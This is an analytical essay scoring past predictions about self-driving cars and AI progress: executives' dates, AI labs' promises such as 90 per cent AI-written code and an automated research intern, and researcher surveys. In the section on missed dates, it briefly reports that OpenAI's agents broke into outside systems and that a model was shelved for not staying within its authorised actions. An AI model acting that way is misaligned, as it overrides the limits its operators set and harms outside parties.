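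Some readings are much more natural than others. Ford and GM clearly meant a taxi without a driver, and missed. Complete autonomy can hardly mean a car that its owner has to watch, so Tesla missed too. Nissan and Google made vaguer predictions. A Nissan buyer in 2019 could take her hands off the wheel on a motorway but had to keep her eyes on the road, and Google's first public passengers in 2017 rode with an employee in the driver's seat. A lenient judge could count both as hits, for a rate of two in five.

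Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that the companies missed all eighteen of the dates that had passed, and that none of the promised things had happened since.

He applies a strict test and doesn't accept Waymo's taxis as driverless, because remote staff give the cars instructions in situations the cars can't handle themselves. This strictness also helps his own record. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major American city before 2032, and by January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one. Under a looser test, some of the executives' predictions would probably be late rather than undelivered,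 and his would be wrong.

The eighteen misses are also weaker evidence than eighteen misses in unrelated fields would be. The executives were judging the same technology at the same time and read about each other's plans. If driving in city traffic was harder than the whole industry believed, that one error explains most of the misses.

### Companies that gave up

Ford had invested heavily in its partner, the start-up Argo AI. Argo closed in October 2022, and Ford shifted to supervised driving, which it could sell sooner. Uber had already handed its self-driving unit to another company in 2020. Apple ended its car project in 2024 after about a decade. Apple had never publicly named a date, so its failure doesn't appear in records of missed deadlines, which cover only companies that talked about their plans.

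GM's Cruise is harder to classify because it delivered a service that later closed. Brooks calls it the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city. In 2023 another car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian for tens of feet. Cruise was not entirely open about the accident, and GM suspended operations that year and closed the service in December 2024. The slip ratio of 2.2 is based on when the first paying passengers rode, so it doesn't reflect the closure.

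### What Waymo delivered late, and then on time

Waymo now runs by far the largest service of this kind in the United States. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, across 15 markets. Someone compiling the record in 2020 would have found little more than a small service in the suburbs of Phoenix.

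The service is still limited. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and so many Waymo cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do that they blocked junctions while waiting. According to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега (*Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*, 2026), California barred the cars from its freeways in November 2026 after incidents that included three of them entering a construction zone. Waymo then stopped commercial freeway trips everywhere. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger.

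Waymo's recent promises have a very different record from its early ones, with seven cities out of seven on time. Brooks notes that Waymo promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and did. It then promised to open in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026. By September it was operating in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and by December teenagers could use it in all five promised cities.

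The most likely reason is that opening in an eighth city mostly repeats what the company did in the first seven. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give the same explanation for why solar farms keep to their budgets. The deadlines were also only about a year away, instead of five. Pooling these promises with the one from 2012 would make the early dates look better than they were and the later ones worse.

### Musk's dates for Tesla

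Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has named more dates for self-driving than anyone else. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) lists full autonomy by 2018, a million driverless taxis by 2020 and unsupervised driving by June 2025. FSD is "Full Self-Driving", Tesla's name for software that still requires customers to watch the road. Electrek is a news site openly scornful of Musk, but the dates are public and Tesla missed them.

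Whether Tesla met the June 2025 date depends on the word "unsupervised". In January of that year, Musk said that Tesla would launch unsupervised self-driving as a paid service in Austin in June. The paid service started that month, but a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat of every car to intervene if necessary, so it was not unsupervised. Tesla removed the employees from some cars in 2026, which gives the full promise a slip ratio of more than 2.

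Musk also promised that the taxis would reach Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but according to Brooks none of those cities had them when the year ended. In October he announced 500 cars for Austin. By November he was talking only of doubling the fleet, which had started at 30 cars, and Brooks had no information that even this had happened. *Tesla-Chef Elon Musk kann seine Versprechen nicht einlösen* (2026) recounts that he had also said half of the American population might have access by the end of the year. Over the same two years, Waymo opened in every city it had promised. But Tesla was promising to expand a service that did not yet work without an employee on board, so the difference between the two records may be due as much to the state of the product as to the habits of the people naming the dates.

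Customers' own cars are further behind. In July 2025 Musk said that owners would be able to add their cars to the taxi network in 2026 (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn't directly own*). In April 2026 he said unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars "probably in the fourth quarter", but that he was guessing. By October the company's date was the second quarter of 2027, and only in areas where its own taxis run, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*.

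Even then, some owners will not get what they paid for unless they replace or upgrade their cars. Musk said in April that cars with Tesla's third-generation computer "simply do not have the capability". Tesla offers those owners a discount on a newer car, or an upgrade that replaces the computer and all the cameras.

Tesla may still technically meet one of its 2026 dates. It plans to sell a few Cybercabs, two-seat cars without a steering wheel or pedals, before the year ends. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that the buyers won't be able to use them. Tesla would therefore meet the date only if it is judged by sales rather than journeys.

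At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk gave a new date, 2027, for self-driving software that works everywhere in the world. Rhein-Zeitung's *Musk* (2026) reports that he would be "shocked" if this did not happen, and Ehsan's *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (2026) reports that he put his confidence at 99 per cent. It is rare and welcome for a forecast to include a probability. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* reports that he was cautious at the same meeting about selling Cybercabs, because owners would need software tools to recover a car that got stuck.

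The new prediction will be hard to score because Musk added that regulators would decide where people could use the software. If most countries refuse permission, he can say at the end of 2027 that the software works and governments are blocking it, and outsiders will have few unsupervised miles to check that claim against. By the end of September 2026, Tesla's taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision, less than 1 per cent of Waymo's total three months earlier. A fairer test would be whether Tesla lets its customers' cars drive unsupervised on any public road in places where the law already allows driverless cars, such as Texas.

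## How have the AI laboratories' own dates turned out?

Companies that build large AI models have met some of their dates and missed others, and whether a date was met often depends on who interprets the promise. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, missed his date for AI writing 90 per cent of code, though Anthropic came close within 14 months. OpenAI announced an automated research intern in the month it had named, using its own definition and measurements. It had also set a deadline of July 2027 for solving the main technical problems of controlling superhuman AI, but dissolved the team working on them after ten months. AI smarter than any human did not arrive by the date Elon Musk gave. In autumn 2026 OpenAI reportedly held back a new model because of its behaviour in tests.

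In the table, the strict reading is what an ordinary listener would have taken the speaker to mean, and the lenient reading is the most favourable meaning the words allow. The table includes these cases because their outcomes differ, so a hit rate calculated from them would be meaningless.

| Promise | Made | Due | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90 per cent of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 | missed | perhaps met at Anthropic, if throwaway scripts count |
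| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | October 2025 | September 2026 | unproven | met |
| Core problems of superintelligence alignment solved (OpenAI) | July 2023 | July 2027 | abandoned in 2024 | not yet due |
| AI smarter than the smartest human (Musk) | April 2024 | end of 2025, or April 2026 | missed | true before he said it |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | – | October 2026 | missed by choice | the model existed |

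### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Amodei made his prediction on 10 March 2025, in an interview that appears in full in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said the world was not far from a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". The latest date for this was therefore 10 September 2025. He also said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. The "may" makes this second statement too weak to score, but a photo caption in Fortune (2025) omitted it and reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code within a year.

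He didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which suggests he was thinking of Anthropic's own engineers. But he was answering a question about jobs across the economy, and Fortune took him to mean 90 per cent of all code.

If he meant everyone's code, he was far off. Nobody measures the share for the whole industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* points out, but the partial figures all fall well short of his prediction. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers, and they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025, a generous count because it includes code that AI only helped with. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*, cites research in the journal *Science*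 that put the share at about 29 per cent for Python functions from the United States on the code-hosting site GitHub. A year after the deadline, Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, reported a survey figure of 47 per cent from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The Information put the question to Claude soon after the deadline, and it graded its maker's prediction "F". That grade was right on this reading, although a chatbot's summary of industry surveys is poor evidence.

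It is harder to tell how close the whole industry has come since. Surveys usually ask developers about their own work, but a few heavy users of AI can produce huge amounts of code. According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*, people and programs saved 1.4 billion changes to code on GitHub in April 2026 and 7.4 billion in September. GitHub attributes the increase to *agents*, AI systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own. If people had made all of April's changes and kept up the same pace, agents would account for about 80 per cent of September's. But agents started only a little over 40 per cent of that month's pull requests, which are proposals to add finished changes to a project. A judge could therefore get very different answers from GitHub's figures for the same month, depending on whether they counted changes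 or pull requests.

Amodei's prediction comes closer to being right on the narrower reading. The most careful attempt to test that reading is Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from October 2025. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, counted *merged* code, the lines that engineers accept into a codebase that colleagues use or that may reach customers. It concluded that AI was writing about half of these lines across Anthropic, and around 90 per cent only on a minority of teams. If single-use scripts are also counted, the share was probably closer to 90 per cent than to 50. Redwood relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Still, most people wouldn't take "90 per cent of a company's code" to include throwaway scripts, and on the usual meaning the prediction was wrong.

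Amodei did not concede this. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, although his prediction would be right at 90% and wrong at 70%. The next month he told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported the "absolutely true" answer.

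Anthropic's later figures are better, though they vary by source. Nolan reports that in January 2026 the head of Claude Code, the company's coding product, said "pretty much 100%" of its code was AI-generated, while a spokesperson said 70 to 90 per cent. The most precise figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines merged in May 2026. According to a footnote, the leadership's estimate of 90 per cent or more includes scripts and experimental code. The company calls its lower figure conservative because it can't trace every line Claude writes and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

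If Anthropic reached 90 per cent around May 2026, the slip ratio was about 2.3, counting from the later end of Amodei's range. That is within the range of 1.5 to 2.5 implied by Redwood's guess in October that the prediction would take 9 to 15 months in all. A ratio of 2.3 is worse than that of most of the construction projects above, but the delay was only a matter of months. Before February 2025 Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. Amodei's critics were right about the date, but anyone who took the missed deadline as a sign that AI would not soon write most of the company's code was proved wrong in less than a year.

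At Google, a much larger and older company, AI generated 25 per cent of new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. The last figure comes from the company's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, and refers to code that engineers then approve. So Google was still short of 90 per cent 13 months after the prediction. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that by October 2026 Pichai no longer thought the percentage meaningful, since AI now had some influence on nearly every line. He preferred to talk about how many changes engineers submitted and how often they had to undo them. He has a point, but if Google stops publishing the percentage, outsiders may never be able to tell when it reaches 90 per cent or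 score predictions about it.

### What the percentage left out

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of only 20 to 40 per cent at a time when AI was probably writing most of the company's merged code. AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which raises AI's share without saving much time.

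Anthropic's 2026 figures have the same problem. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of it. The rest could be up to 1.6 times everything an engineer merged per day in 2024, so the percentage alone doesn't show that people were typing less. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

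Amodei complained that people had called his prediction false "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". The complaint was fair, because at the original event he said that programmers would still have to decide what an application should do, how it should fit with other code and whether its design was secure. But he had also mentioned the figure while explaining his worries about employment, which encouraged people to read it as a prediction of job losses.

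At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which puts the latest date at January 2027. He again hedged with "might", and "most or all" covers a wide range of outcomes, but this prediction is at least about the engineering work itself, which is what people had thought he was predicting the first time.

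Redwood interpreted Amodei's "I think we'll be there in three to six months" as roughly a 65 per cent chance of success within six months. Even someone who judges such odds perfectly will miss about one date in three, so a single miss is only weak evidence against him. Redwood was more concerned that he had not admitted the miss, because Anthropic has also predicted AI with the abilities of a Nobel Prize winner by early 2027, and the public will need an honest account if that is wrong too. Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast covering a decade, but almost any miss would count as a hit if it were applied to a six-month deadline.

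### The research intern

OpenAI set two dated goals for automating its own research, the first for September 2026 and the second for March 2028. In the October 2025 broadcast that introduced both, according to Engadget, Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September. He did not define "intern-level". "Plausible" is too weak for a forecast, so the September 2026 date, like the March 2028 one, was a target.

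Six months before the deadline, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) gave a rough definition of the goal, an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the goal met on 6 September 2026, so the slip ratio is about 1. However, it defined the intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take an experienced person a few days. OpenAI had kept the task length but dropped "autonomous" and added human direction.

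Most of the evidence concerns how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. In mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. The research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour, whereas before June it had used less agent time than human labour. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though the company had more computing power by then.

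OpenAI's figure of 3.1 counts the time its agents ran, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of "research output" for every human day. An agent that spends eight hours on an experiment nobody can use adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding something important. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* is more careful and treats the number as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents. We can't infer from that how many researchers the agents could replace.

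The figures on success are more relevant to the definition. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

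Even if the agents had succeeded at every task of that length, they would have completed fewer than half without someone stepping in, and any failures would lower that share. Not every intervention happened because an agent needed help, since a researcher may have changed her mind about what she wanted. The agents were also probably better at the end of the six months than at the beginning. But researchers presumably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage, so a random sample of their work would be harder.

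The promised intern was also supposed to handle tasks of a few days, several times longer than these. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, and its written account gives no success rate for tasks that would take days. A lenient judge could still say OpenAI kept the promise, because an agent that can do such a task with a person directing it meets the September definition even if it usually fails. The word "autonomous" encouraged a stricter reading, in which a researcher hands over a three-day job and normally gets a usable result back. Nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI has met that standard.

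### Marking one's own work

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and then announced the result. Its reviewer thinks the numbers are probably accurate. That seems right, since the company volunteered the intervention figure, which weakens its own case, and warned that some of its other measurements are easy to make but hard to interpret. The problem is that OpenAI never said publicly, before the deadline, how often the intern would have to succeed or how much help it could have. The company could therefore look at the system it had in September and decide that it was an intern.

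The same company would probably have been somewhat embarrassed if it had announced the goal and then said nothing. When a promise has no agreed threshold, its maker has a strong reason to conclude that it has been met, and others have almost no way to dispute this. The maker can be sincere in that conclusion. Amodei may well have believed that his prediction had come true, because he knew of teams where it had.

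Self-reported success rates are also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding tasks its staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly finished the job without corrections. OpenAI's successes include tasks in which people intervened. If both companies promised "80 per cent success" by some date, they could be promising quite different things.

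Some of a laboratory's reports about itself are more reliable than others. Anthropic's most flattering numbers came from individuals speaking or posting informally, and the number in its own publication, with the method in a footnote, was lower. Redwood had recommended in October 2025 giving more trust to specific claims in a company's formal documents, because more people check them. Someone scoring a laboratory's promise should therefore wait for the formally published figure if one is likely to appear, and record the informal one separately.

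### Superalignment, a promise without a team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". *Alignment* means making an AI system do what people intend, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human. The company called the goal extremely ambitious and admitted success was not guaranteed. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike would lead a new team, which would receive 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

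Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team never received the share of computing power it had been promised.

Read literally, the promise can't fail until July 2027, and OpenAI still employs people who work on alignment. But there is little sign that the company is close to keeping it. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that improves itself without human help. Kahn describes an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

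The team had planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then have it do much of the work. OpenAI now wants an automated researcher by March 2028 and argues that it could do alignment research too. If this is the same idea, the target date for the old plan's first step is now eight months after the original deadline for the whole plan.

If predictions were updated only at their deadlines, Superalignment would be listed as open for four years, although the organised effort ended after ten months. It would be more accurate to list it as abandoned in May 2024, and to change the entry if somebody solves the problem by July 2027. Years before the deadline, outsiders could in principle also have checked whether the promised computing power was provided. When an organisation names a distant date, some of the earliest evidence is whether it provides the money, people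 and machines it said the work would need.

### Musk's dates for artificial general intelligence

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but there is no agreed test for it. In April 2024 Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that if AGI means AI "smarter than the smartest human", it would probably arrive "next year, within two years". "Next year" means by the end of 2025, and "within two years" means by April 2026. He had predicted a similar date in a 2020 interview with the New York Times, when he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in less than five years.

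Both dates passed without such a system, on any ordinary understanding of the words. In June 2026 Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to praise its models, still found large gaps in their judgment about which goals to pursue. OpenAI's researchers were still stepping in on tasks of a few hours, which is more supervision than a system smarter than everyone at everything would need.

The lenient reading, in which AI only has to beat the smartest human at some single task, does not help Musk much either. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov at chess 27 years before the interview, so under that reading the prediction was already true when Musk made it and gave Tangen no information. A judge should reject any reading that was already satisfied on the day of the promise.

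Musk said "probably", and if that meant a 60 per cent chance, a single miss is unremarkable. The miss should be counted separately from the many dates he has missed for Tesla, because he directs Tesla's engineers and could have a reasonable idea of their progress. The arrival of AGI depended on several competing companies, most of which he did not control, so his statement about it was a forecast about an industry, like Simon and Newell's.

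### Dates missed on purpose

In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI chose to miss the October date, whereas most of the late projects in the earlier sections were late because the work took longer than expected.

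Whether OpenAI missed its date depends on whether the date was for a capability or a product. The company was able to test the model in September, so a prediction that a more capable successor to GPT-6 Astra would exist by October could count as correct, but a prediction that the public could use it by then could not. One could object that staying within its authority is part of what makes an AI agent useful, so a model held back for failing to do so was not finished on time.

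Laboratories have delayed releases for safety before. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was, and that this arguably lost it the attention ChatGPT then received. A laboratory that has fallen behind could give the same explanation, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Anthropic's account is more believable because the delay had an obvious commercial cost, but it still comes from the company itself.

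A pause may also delay progress less than it first appears. After its agents broke into outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra models further, and the computing power they used in the kinds of training it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. Restrictions like these would delay a date tied to one named model, but they might hardly affect the date for a general capability if another model could reach it.

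Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. If he is right, predictions based on past records will give dates that are too early for the public release of new systems, because those records come mostly from a time when developers released a working model as soon as they could.

### Entering such promises in a record

The laboratories' dates can still be scored. Where a strict and a lenient reading give different results, the compiler can count the case both ways and report the hit rate as a range. A narrow range would mean that vague wording matters little in that class of promises, while a very wide one would make the class useless for prediction. She can also record who judged each hit and recalculate the rate without the promises that only their makers say were kept.

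When a laboratory abandons or deliberately delays a system, the record should include the reason as well as the date, because how to count the case depends on the question being asked. A hospital planning to use a promised system only needs to know when it will arrive, so it should count a safety pause like any other delay. An investor judging whether a chief executive understands the technology should ask when the system first worked, and exclude any months the company then held it back.

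## How have outside forecasters of AI done?

People who forecast AI without promising to build it have expected progress both sooner and later than it came. The dates that early forecasters gave for human-level AI passed long ago, and in early 2026 AI was advancing at about 65 per cent of the pace described in a widely read scenario, by its writers' own estimate. But forecasters in 2021 greatly underestimated how well AI would soon do at maths, and in the summer of 2022 AI researchers expected to wait four to ten years for things that ChatGPT did that November.

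A prediction is *too early* if the event comes after the predicted date, and *too late* if the event comes before it. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so no prediction of it can yet have proved too late. Every dated prediction has either failed or is still open, which makes forecasters look over-optimistic even if most of the open predictions eventually turn out to be too late.

### Dates for human-level AI

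Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In *How We’re Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. They reduced each prediction to a single year and found that about a third placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed had placed it similarly far ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also rejected the popular idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

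Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this came from a spreadsheet error, as both authors accept. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert intuition, but they read it as recording whether the person was an expert. Some people, including Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong then divided the predictions by occupation. Of the researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54 per cent chose dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but they suggest that these two groups do differ.

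The paper also gives reasons to expect poor forecasts that are independent of the spreadsheet. People forecast well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and someone predicting human-level AI has neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish *grind*, which takes a lot of work of a known kind, from *insight*, which needs an idea nobody has had yet. Waymo's openings in new cities were mostly grind. Forecasters can estimate grind reasonably well, but they would have to show that human-level AI needs no new insight before applying such an estimate to it.

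Muehlhauser (2016) warns in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* against drawing strong conclusions from the collection. An edited version contains 65 predictions. AI's first researchers made five of them before 1971, and other people made only three more by 1992. Most of the rest date from 2000 or later and are still open. The predictions are also not independent, since 18 came from a close group of futurists who shared mailing lists in the 1990s and 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

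The few old predictions look unusually optimistic. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that the median prediction in the edited collection put AI 30 years away, and that all six predictions made before 1980 put it closer than that. If early and late predictions were alike, the chance of this would be 1 in 64.

Even the famous failed predictions can be hard to score. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". He denied saying it, and the article had many errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage he said people would keep an economic advantage in many jobs, so he may not have meant human-level AI.

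Surveys give a fairer picture of what researchers thought at the time than public predictions do, because they include people who had no wish to make an exciting public statement. According to Muehlhauser, 67 British and American computer scientists answered a survey in 1972. Of these, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent, the largest group, in more than 50. Nobody had built it by 2022, so the first two groups, nearly six in ten, were too early. In later data, AI Impacts found that around half of the surveys gave later dates than comparable people gave in public, often by about a decade.

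Correct predictions that something will *not* happen attract much less attention. In a companion study, Muehlhauser (2016) confidently predicted that there would be no human-level AI by 2026, and he was right. He suggested defining human-level AI as AI that could do 95 per cent of occupations at least as well as the median worker, after six months' training or less.

### The 32 milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers about 32 narrow tasks, including folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. For each task, she asked how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year if it tried.

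Levermore (2023) scored the answers in February 2023. Allowing for the extra year a laboratory might need, he judged that AI had done ten of the tasks. The researchers' median forecasts had implied a total of about nine. The forecasts became less accurate when he multiplied or divided all the waiting times by 1.5.

The researchers were much less accurate about which tasks AI would do first. The median researcher had given eight of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being done by then, and AI had done four of them. It had also done six of the other 24.

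Levermore's scores support the same conclusion. He used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, slightly better than the 0.22 they would have scored by giving every task the same 28 per cent chance (nine in 32). Levermore's method penalises the researchers somewhat, because he rounded their probabilities down to 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

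He found that AI had progressed faster than the forecasters expected in writing text and code, and slower in robotics and playing games. The four tasks they had wrongly thought likely were three video games and folding laundry. The failures in games are surprising because a game is a well-defined problem with a clear score. Laboratories may have lost interest in Angry Birds once language models started to work. The question was about what a laboratory could do if it chose to, so some of these predictions may have been right.

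Grace's phrasing of the question also changed the answers. When she asked for the year in which AI would have an even chance of producing a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years away, but when she asked how likely such a song was within ten years, the median answer was 27.5 per cent. Recording only the first answers would make researchers look more optimistic than recording only the second, though both came from the same survey.

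Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, surveying mostly different researchers. Alexander compares the two surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his own grading in 2023, the 2016 researchers had been too early on six tasks and too late on six. The 2022 researchers had been too late on nine and too early on none.

The second result partly reflects when he did the grading. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 none of the forecasts could have been too early yet. But the researchers had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so soon. If they had been well calibrated, no more than about three of the 32 tasks should have happened that early. Some of the tasks had already been done before the survey. An AI had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median researcher expected this in 2027.

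Alexander suspects that many of the researchers chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of making a detailed estimate. Such people give the same waiting time whenever you ask, so their dates move one year later with each year that passes. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, about halfway between a fixed date and a fixed waiting time. Muehlhauser thought he saw predictions of human-level AI move later by a full year each year. The researchers did change their minds about maths, moving their predicted date for success in the Putnam, a hard American maths competition for students, from 2051 to 2027.

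A tournament in the same year gave forecasters stronger incentives to think carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 *superforecasters*, people with good records on shorter-range questions, and 89 experts. For four months it rewarded both groups for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports their forecasts of when an AI would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old video game. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90 per cent interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other topic in the tournament. Forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT came out, and nobody can yet tell which group was closer.

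### Forecasting a score for a fixed day

A forecast of a score on a fixed day is a better test of bias, because the forecast can be too high or too low and either error will be clear on that day. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned a competition to forecast AI's scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition-style maths problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9 per cent. The median forecast for 2025 was 52 per cent, which surprised Steinhardt because he had expected much slower progress.

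By 2025 a model had scored more than 97 per cent on a 500-problem subset. The forecasters' range had been roughly 40 to 60 per cent, although the website they used made it hard to enter a wider one. They underestimated progress in the competition's first and second years, and in the second they also did worse than Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

A later group did much better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made forecasts around the end of 2024 for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

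| Quantity | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
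| Americans calling technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. They were 12 to 20 points too low for OSWorld and Cybench, and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified. People who answered late had less far to extrapolate on FrontierMath, because while the survey was open OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2 to 24 per cent.

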